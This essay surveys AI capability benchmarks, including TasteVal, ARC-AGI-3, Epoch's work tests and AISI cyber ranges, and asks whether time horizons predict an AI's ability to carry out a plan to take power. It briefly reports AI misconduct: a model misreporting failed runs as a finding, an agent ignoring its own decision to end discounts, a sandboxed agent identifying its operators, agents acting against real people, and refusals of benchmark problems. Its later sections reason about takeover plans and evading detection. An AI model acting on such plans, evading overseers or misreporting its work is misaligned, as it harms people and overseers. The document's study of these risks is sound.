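*CodeTaste* applies a similar idea to refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. It uses 100 large refactorings from open-source projects in six programming languages. It tests whether agents can carry out a refactoring from detailed instructions, which they do reasonably well. It separately tests whether they choose the kinds of changes that human developers chose. The benchmark checks that the code still passes its tests and that the agent made the intended structural changes. A low score for choosing changes is harder to interpret than one for carrying out instructions, because a different refactoring might have been just as good.

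Another approach is to measure how quickly an agent learns. *Introducing LEAPBench*, which presents a test of how efficiently models learn from experiments, points out that most benchmarks record only the result at a fixed point. Such a benchmark gives two models the same score if both have found the same best design after 30 attempts, even if one of them had a design almost as good after five.

In ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), the hidden state is a set of rules. ARIA, a British government research agency, builds virtual worlds and gives an AI system called Albert three to six instruments to study each one. Some instruments take measurements, some change the world, and some do both. Albert has up to 24 hours and consists of several agents with separate roles, including a Director that decides when to submit a theory. Since the designers know the true rules, they can judge what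 Albert learned without asking it to build anything. ARIA cautions that these worlds are not real laboratories, and the simulated instruments lack the complicated interfaces of real equipment.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

The most informative test of this kind with current models is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which has models choose experiments but keeps fixed how the experiments are executed. It covers eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning a model and protecting one against adversarial prompts. The researchers keep the problems' details secret so that developers can't train on them.

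The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and can cancel any experiment that is going badly. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a processor for training AI models. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

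This is information gathering in the same sense as pressing an untested button. The Researcher knows what it has to maximise but not how the score will respond to different data, models or training methods. It can learn this only by running experiments, and even an uninformative experiment uses up some of its limited time. Most coding benchmarks don't penalise information gathering in the way TasteVal does.

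The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing time a model and a human expert need to reach the same score. Their final scores are rarely equal, so the comparison uses the worse of the two. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert has at the end of the 40 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and took the best attempt on each problem. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and worked with the same coding agent, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. The comparison favors the experts because their figure uses only the best attempts, while Opus 5.5's is an average over six runs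 per problem.

The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused one, and the interval for its multiplier of 1.7 includes 1, so it may be no more efficient than the best experts. The figure for Opus 5.5 also appears to be indirect, because the method compares each of the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converts the result using Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts.

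Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both can be true because progress on a problem usually slows down. If an expert's last 20 hours raised the score only slightly, a model that is slightly better throughout can match the expert's final score in half the time. An expert who stopped improving after 25 hours also counts as having used all 40. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean the results were 2.3 times as good.

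A model may also need fewer experiments because it already knows a good training method, rather than because it explores well. The problems are new, but general knowledge about training models still helps. Comparing the scores of the Researchers' first submissions would show how much of Opus 5.5's lead existed before it had learned anything from the results.

### What the fixed coder and the clear score leave out

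The Researcher never sees the code, so it can't waste computing time on its own programming mistakes, but it also can't notice something odd in the code and follow it up. The coding agent writes the reports, so it does much of the recording too. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that this arrangement made models look worse than they would when working alone, but their finding doesn't show how often a model working alone would misread a result because of a bug.

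An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect suggests that these other skills matter. Agents competed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest. The company found that models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results, and a ranking by final result does not separate these differences.

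The clear score is probably the larger simplification. The Researcher sees how well it did on validation data after each submission, so it always knows whether it is making progress. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they note that this may overstate how far AI has come in automating research judgment. They define research taste to include choosing which problems to work on, but TasteVal gives the model its problem. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, the agent must also work out the goal.

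AI models seem to be worse at choosing problems than at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better questions.

That kind of judgment is also much harder to score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labeled with the one experienced researchers preferred. Nobody had to carry out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with the researchers' preferences rather than how well the research turns out. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels only 77% of the time, so when a model disagrees with a label, the model may not be wrong.

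## Working out the goal without instructions

Unlike in most of the tests so far, the agent in ARC-AGI-3 is not given its goal and cannot ask anyone about it. It knows only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out the rules and what counts as winning from the game itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the benchmark in March 2026. Of its 135 small puzzle games, 25 are public, and the foundation reserves 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition.

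### The grid, the actions and the levels

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. After each action, the game shows the new grid and waits for the next one. The player can see which actions are available and how many levels are complete, but is not told what the shapes represent, what the keys do or what ends a level.

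Each public game has six to ten levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things fall or chase others.

About ten members of the public tried each game, once and without practice, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It therefore describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is easy to mistake for the share of attempts that succeeded. In the data released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games. All ten testers finished the game R11L, but only 2 of 14 finished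 BP35. Testers had about 20 minutes per game, so some might have finished with more time.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score compares the agent's number of actions on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The technical report's text gives this maximum, but its equation squares the 1.15 as well. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25% for the level. To save money, the foundation stops an agent after five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

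Later levels count for more. If *S* is the score on level *l*, and zero for a level the agent did not complete, then

game score = Σ (*l* × *S*) ÷ Σ *l*

The game score also can't exceed what the agent would get for completing the same levels at exactly the human pace. For example, an agent that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

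These rules make low scores hard to interpret. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, taking three times as many actions as people do, would score about 0.5%. It would have learned something about every game, but the score would look like total failure.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical tester achieved, because the baseline leaves out people who failed the level, just as METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

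Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think or run calculations for any length of time between moves. This favors careful planning over trying everything.

### Finding out what wins in LS20

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a preview version of LS20, one of the public games. The player has four arrow keys. After a few presses, the player can see which shape moves and that a status bar counts down the remaining steps. If the steps run out, the level restarts.

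The level also contains an exit, a key and an object that changes the key's shape, none of them labelled. A player may first guess that reaching the exit is enough. If nothing happens there, that guess is much less likely to be right, and the player has reason to find out what the other objects do. Once the key has the right shape, the exit works and the next level appears. Completing the level is the only feedback the game gives about the goal.

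A win still leaves some doubt about the rule. Suppose one visit to the shape-changing object happens to give the key the right shape. The player might conclude that the rule is "visit the object, then the exit" or "make the key fit, then go to the exit". Both rules predict the win, so it does not favor either. A later level where the key needs two changes would distinguish them. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a language model playing these games, also warns that completing a level can leave competing explanations unresolved.

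Later levels require the player to know more. Level 2 introduces stations that refill the player's steps, and level 3 gives the key a color as well as a shape. Each station on level 2 works only once. In tests for *Schema* (2026), a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program, an agent without the harness's checks assumed it could reuse the stations. It continued for 42 actions after its prediction first proved wrong, returned to a used station and ran out of steps.

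In FT09, another public game, the goal is an arrangement of colors rather than a place to reach, and the player has to treat part of the board as instructions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which neighboring tiles must match a reference color and which must differ from it.

### From below 1% to 100%

Agents can complete a surprising number of levels by searching without any idea of the goal. In the 2025 preview, Rudakov and colleagues gave several agents up to 4,000 actions on each of three private games. An agent that moved at random completed six levels, one more than an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write code. A program that mapped the screens it had seen and tried untested actions completed ten. Such methods earn little credit under the full benchmark's action-based score.

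At launch in March 2026, the four frontier models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
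| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an article on the results that the foundation released on December 4.

The competition is harder in some ways, because entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware. The AI company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an openly available model for nine hours on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Nine months earlier, the best commercial models had scored below 1%, though on a different set of games.

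### What the harness keeps

The table's last two columns differ in what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in July because the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

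The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit fits about 42 grids. Some levels take people more than 42 moves, and a player who is still exploring needs more moves than one who knows the rules.

OpenAI changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, and *compaction* replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but these are general settings it already used in its products, and they add no information about the games.

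The foundation had good reasons to be wary of custom harnesses. Before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had built the harness around three other public games, so the foundation concluded that such engineering helps on some games but not others. But the TR87 result also shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play.

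The two sides are now fairly close. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that general settings available to every customer are fair, provided that testers report the settings and the price. He still rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores for Astra, one from the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and one from a harness that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

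| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning on each turn raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with preserved reasoning. We would expect this if much of the extra reasoning went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. With the standard harness, the maximum effort setting also cost less than medium, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

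Competition systems often keep their memory in files. In Frieder's system, each agent tests guesses about a game in short batches of actions. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long. The files resemble a belief state, though the agent sorts guesses into confirmed and rejected instead of assigning them probabilities.

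### Whether the gap measures memory or exploration

Memory explains most of the gap between Astra's scores on the two harnesses, which were about 60% and nearly 100%. The model, the games and the information about the rules were the same in both. Astra could not have gained that much from remembering its own thoughts unless it could already explore and infer goals.

Memory explains less of the earlier failures. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% with both settings on, and the public games are easier than the private ones. A lack of tools and good working procedures seems to explain some of the remaining failures.

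Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran the same model on the public games in OpenAI's Codex harness, where it could write files and programs. At maximum effort it scored 89.6%. The conditions were more generous than OpenAI's, since the agent received a description of how the games work in general and could take up to 1,500 actions per level. Rodionov then changed how the agent worked without telling it anything more about the rules of any game:

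| Version of the agent | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Encouraged to stop and report when unsure | 34.9% | 91.0% |
| Same, with a script that restarts lost levels | 45.9% | 93.3% |
| Agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% | 97.9% |

In the second version, a script reminded the agent of the goal and told it to carry on, but nobody answered its reports. In the third, the script took over the agent's existing rule of restarting a level after losing it. Both changes helped, especially with the weaker model, which suggests that these agents had useful information they did not use well. However, the better versions also used more computation, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

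Separating memory from exploration is also somewhat artificial. An agent that forgets which keys it has tried must press them again, so its action count looks the same as that of an agent that explores carelessly. Planning affects the score as well. In one *Schema* test, a model entered a level with an account of the rules that passed all 252 checks against recorded moves. It still took 233 actions to finish when it worked out its routes by hand, compared with 65 when the harness planned them.

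More checking is not always better. *Guessing Without Momentum* points out that written descriptions fill up the model's context, checks use computation, and exploratory moves lower the score. An agent therefore has to decide which guesses are worth testing, which is a value-of-information problem.

### How people and models form hypotheses

Action counts can't show what a player was thinking. Someone who pushes the same object five times may be running an experiment, carrying out a plan or refusing to give up a wrong idea. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore had people think aloud while playing the public games. They compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 119 completed games by language models in three harnesses, including Schema.

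People and models both used what they already knew. People drew analogies with things outside the game in 26% of their games, and models did so in 22%. One person took an object in BP35 for a teleport pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it did not work. People also recognised 4% of rules before seeing them in action, while models recognised between 7% and 11%, depending on the system. In TU93, one participant guessed that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it before anything had confirmed this.

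People described a rule loosely in 50% of their games, compared with 14% for models. A person might say that an enemy follows the player, then plan a detour around it without knowing how many moves it lags behind. Models more often recorded exact distances and timings.

People and models differed most clearly in how they treated uncertainty about the goal. The researchers recorded 57 occasions on which people had not worked out a level's goal and 83 on which models had not. Models had at least one specific candidate goal on 95% of their occasions, compared with 63% for people. In AR25, for instance, a model noted that the goal was unknown and listed possibilities such as aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template.

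People also seemed more willing to try something just to see what would happen. Of the actions they took at least partly to gain information, 41% explored something unfamiliar without a specific guess in mind, compared with 11% for models. Testing a guess accounted for 49% in both groups. But the researchers put another 36% of the models' information-seeking actions into a mixed category that they hardly used for people. If many of those actions included open-ended exploration, the real difference is much smaller.

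Models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, and people accepted 15. Each group later corrected about three quarters of its own. The two counts aren't a fair comparison of accuracy, as Liu and colleagues also note, because models write down many explicit claims while people leave much of what they believe unsaid.

On average, people recognised a rule 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for models. This is weak evidence that people learn more slowly, because the researchers asked them to explain their thinking in detail rather than finish quickly. The study includes only completed games, so it shows how successful players think but provides little evidence about why others fail. A language model did most of the labelling, although the researchers' spot checks found few mistakes.

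### What the games make easy

Agents in ARC-AGI-3 are told to win but not what winning requires. Every level has a winning state, and the game moves on as soon as the agent reaches it, so an agent that finds the answer by chance still knows it has succeeded. The goal also doesn't depend on what a particular person wants, which can be hard to infer even from a written request.

Players can learn the basic idea on the first level at little risk. Random play wins the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts, whereas the foundation rejects later levels if random play wins more than once in 10,000. By the time players reach those later levels, they have seen at least one example of winning, and most of what they learned from it still applies.

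Nothing changes between turns, so an agent can think for an hour and return to the same grid. In the preview games, the same action in the same state always had the same result, so one careful test showed what an action did in that state. Most rules in the current games are directly visible in what changes on the screen. Liu and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should include hidden states, chance and delayed effects.

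Mistakes do little lasting harm. Some games have an undo action, and a player who runs out of steps restarts the level. A bad experiment lowers the score by adding actions, but it doesn't destroy anything the player needs later. An agent can therefore press an unknown button to find out what it does, with little risk.

Some harnesses make the task easier still. Rodionov gave the agent a description of the general objective, the actions, the levels and when to restart, but not the rules of individual games. The agent still had to work out those rules, but it had already been told what kind of game it was playing.

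## What the tests say about open-world plans

People also use time horizons to judge projects much larger than office work. In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Adam Scholl (2025) notes that METR has suggested a horizon of tens of hours for automating a substantial part of AI research, and one month for doing catastrophic harm to society. On this reading, a rising horizon indicates how soon a hostile AI could carry out a plan to take power.

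### The argument from specified tasks

The main objection to that reading is that the tasks used to measure time horizons give the agent a goal and most of the information it needs from the environment. Agents do much worse when they have to discover either one. A plan to take power would require discovering both, so an agent with a one-month time horizon probably could not carry out a one-month plan of that kind.

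Scholl's own argument is mainly about grading. Somebody could write a precise, automatic test for each of METR's tasks, so the criteria for a solution were known in advance, and partial progress could often be measured too. He expects such problems to be easier than others because their solutions are closer to what people already know. Developers can also train a model on the criteria until it does well. He thinks tasks like "conquering humanity" are different in both respects.

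He also doubts that working time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three fifths as hard as the discovery.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued in 2025 that an AI with a one-hour time horizon can still fail at writing emails, most of which take less than an hour, because it lacks the information it needs. An AI answering a job offer doesn't know whether the user wants the job or is free to talk on Thursday, and an AI following up on a conversation doesn't know what was said in it. Epoch AI also reports an estimate based on chess that would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although nobody would have trusted them with a day of office work.

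### What the horizon's defenders reply

One reader replied to Scholl that the horizon trend is an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws that relate a model's prediction error to the computing power used to train it. Those laws have been useful even though nobody could work out from first principles which abilities would follow. One of the METR paper's authors added that the paper had tested whether its results carry over to other work, for example in its messiness analysis. Scholl answered that these were narrow checks for a measure meant to predict when AI will be able to transform the world.

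Another participant in the discussion separated the growth rate of AI time horizons from their current length, which seems right to me. On this view, METR's results are some evidence that horizons will keep growing at a similar pace on other kinds of work, but they provide almost no evidence of what an AI can do today on the tasks that matter most.

The distinction matters because overstating the horizon by a fixed factor implies only a limited delay. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, if the true horizon for open-world plans were a tenth of the measured one, it would reach any given length about 14 months later. If it were a hundredth, the delay would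 be about 28 months.

That calculation assumes that both horizons grow at the same pace, which Scholl disputes. He compares it to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Simple skills probably come before transformative ones, but knowing when the simple ones arrive may not help much in predicting when the transformative ones will.

### How far the tasks fit the description

METR's tasks supply the goal but only part of the environment, so it is an exaggeration to say that they involve no discovery.

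The same pattern holds for tests outside software. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including GDPval. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. METR's newest tasks are more open-ended, and as a result capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues write in their title.

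### Knowing what someone wants and knowing how the world works

Many of the large losses in earlier tests occurred because agents didn't know what the user wanted. An agent may understand spreadsheets well and still color a header the wrong shade of blue because it doesn't know which shade the user wants. When Huang and colleagues removed the goal, agents mostly failed because nobody had told them what to do.

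A system pursuing its own aim already knows the goal, which the robot in an assistance game has to infer. An AI writing Epoch AI's emails for its own purposes would not need to know whether the user wants the job, but it would still need to know what was said in the earlier conversation. The losses from missing goals are therefore poor evidence about hostile plans.

A user's request also tends to have one right answer, while a system with its own aim can usually reach it in several ways. If an instruction has four reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that guesses at random will succeed 25% of the time. A system with four possible routes to its aim, each with an independent 25% chance of working, will succeed 68% of the time if it can try them all.

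The separation is not complete, because a plan that involves people requires predicting what they want, for example to persuade them to cooperate. A rough idea may be enough for that, whereas an assistant can fail by getting one detail wrong.

The more relevant tests state the goal but hide part of the environment. Older models often did badly on these tests, but recent ones do much better, at least when the environment is stable and responds immediately. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls this a step change in exploring new environments. The claim that agents do much worse when they must discover their environment was well supported for models from 2024 and 2025, but is considerably weaker for those from late 2026.

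### Finding workable intermediate goals

A system that knows its final aim still has to decide what to do first. For example, an agent trying to make a company the country's largest seller of garden tools could lower prices, open shops or buy a competitor. If it lowers prices and sales rise for a month, the cause might be the prices or the warm weather. The agent gets no signal that it has completed a step, as it would when finishing a level in a game.

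Scholl's point about known progress criteria applies here with more force than the missing-goal experiments do. An agent can know exactly what it wants and have no reliable measure of whether it is getting closer. ARC-AGI-3 tells the agent when it has finished a level, and TasteVal gives the Researcher a validation score after each submission, so strong results on either are limited evidence about plans without such signals. (Whether agents can manage plans with many branches, steps they can't undo or a need for near-perfect reliability are separate questions.)

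Epoch AI's tests of its own work come closer. Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them against the standard it expects of employees. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

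A plan can go wrong partway through when the agent misreads evidence it already has. In a task that required a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Any later experiment based on that conclusion would have started from a false belief.

A second round in November covered newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in an agent that has to judge its own intermediate results.

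Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar general scores can evidently differ a good deal on this kind of work, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks may not even rank models correctly on messier ones.

These results don't apply directly to plans for taking power. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, and some of the requirements reflect Epoch's taste. Hong, Burnham and Bye criticise Fable 5.1 for a cluttered chart, but a hostile system would have little need for a tidy chart. The threshold is also high, since a model that meets 82% of the requirements still fails. But models can reach the standard on some tasks. The group removed a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and in November two Claude models reached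 a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

### A shop with a broad goal

Project Vend tested an agent on a broad goal over a longer period. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent's goal was to make a profit, and it had to find suppliers, choose stock and set prices by itself. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who could try to talk it into bad deals.

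The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they were worth. It also offered a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, the agent announced an end to the discounts but went back to offering them within days, so missing information doesn't explain that mistake.

Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and the shop did considerably better in a second phase with newer ones. Part of the improvement came from a procedure that made the agent check prices before quoting them. Like Fang and Ke's robot arm, the agent could gather the information once something prompted it to. The agent also faced much less pressure in a friendly office than it would from real opponents, although some customers enjoyed tricking it.

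### When the other side does not want to be understood

The simulated users in most clarification tests answer truthfully and cooperate with the agent. A system trying to take power would have to learn about people who want it to fail. These people would hide information, change their behavior once they became suspicious, and perhaps notice its inquiries.

The tiger problem shows how much it can matter whether gathering information is dangerous. If the agent can leave without penalty, then listening twice and opening a door only if the two sounds agree is worth about 3.0 after subtracting the penalties for listening. Suppose each listen also has a one-in-ten chance of alerting a guard, who throws the agent out for a loss of 20. With everything else unchanged, the same plan is now worth about −1.7, so the agent should leave without listening.

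Deception can make information harmful. Suppose someone secretly reverses three sounds in ten, so that the sounds are right only 64% of the time instead of 85%. An agent that doesn't know this will still open a door after two agreeing sounds, expecting to gain 6.7 on average but actually losing about 16. The earlier proof that information cannot hurt relies on two assumptions that an opponent can undermine: that asking leaves the agent's options unchanged, and that the agent has correct expectations about the answers.

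Opponents also remove much of the advantage of having several routes. The system with four routes succeeded 68% of the time because it could try each one. If the first failure leads the other side to block the rest, its chance of success falls back to 25%.

This is probably the best reason to think that horizons overstate an AI's capacity for hostile plans, and the clarification benchmarks hardly test it. But a real opponent may be much less alert than the guard in the example. People overlook warnings, and many organisations don't monitor their systems closely.

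Some evidence suggests that hiding information from an agent is hard. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had set up those countermeasures in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have done against someone who was watching and responding.

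AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The incident is a reason to take the risk seriously outside simulations. It is weaker evidence about whether agents can complete a long plan while people try to stop them, because acting against people who aren't expecting it is much easier.

### AISI's simulated networks

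The closest tests to a hostile plan in an unfamiliar environment are AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built by its experts. The agent starts with a goal and access to the network, but has to find out what the network contains and how to proceed. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems.

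AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports the first completion of The Last Ones. AISI added results for two more systems in May. A dash means AISI's reports give no figure.

| Model | The Last Ones: completed | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
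| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be chance. Even so, the results are good evidence that agents can act in environments nobody has explained to them. They may also understate what the models could do, because AISI found that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

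AISI's smaller, self-contained cyber tasks allow a rough comparison. Mythos Preview completed all six of those that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On The Last Ones, it failed in at least four of ten attempts with a limit 40 times as high. We would expect this if navigating a network adds difficulty that a task's length doesn't capture. But The Last Ones is also longer than any of the self-contained tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and one range is not enough to separate the two explanations.

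AISI says the ranges have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that real networks often have, and that agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The experts also arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so a route to the end always exists. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least some small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but it can't tell from the tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI listed the same gaps again in July.

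The ranges therefore test whether an agent can discover its environment under favorable conditions. They don't test whether it could choose such a target as a useful step toward a larger aim, or learn about the target without being noticed.

### Why horizons might understate ability

Human working times include the time people spend finding things out, such as the time METR's contractors spent learning unfamiliar code. A plan's need for discovery therefore shows that a horizon is too long only if agents are worse at discovery, relative to people, than at the rest of the work.

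A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, 60 to find things out and 40 to act on them, and an agent has a 100-hour horizon for acting. The figures in the table come from applying the simplified formula for METR's curve, *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*), to each part and multiplying the results.

| Agent's horizon for finding things out | Chance of completing both parts |
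|---|---|
| 20 hours | 18% |
| 100 hours | 45% |
| 400 hours | 62% |

The argument from specified tasks requires something like the first row. The last row is also plausible for some kinds of discovery, because agents read much faster than people and an operator can run many copies of an agent at once. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models could already retrieve information quickly from texts that would take most people days to read.

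Fast reading helps most when the answer is written down where the agent can reach it. It helps much less when the agent has to wait weeks to see whether a step worked, or when the people who know the answer don't want the agent to find out. A plan to take power would involve both kinds of discovery in unknown proportions, so we can't tell from current tests which row is closest. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which should at least show how much less often agents succeed when someone is looking for the intruder.
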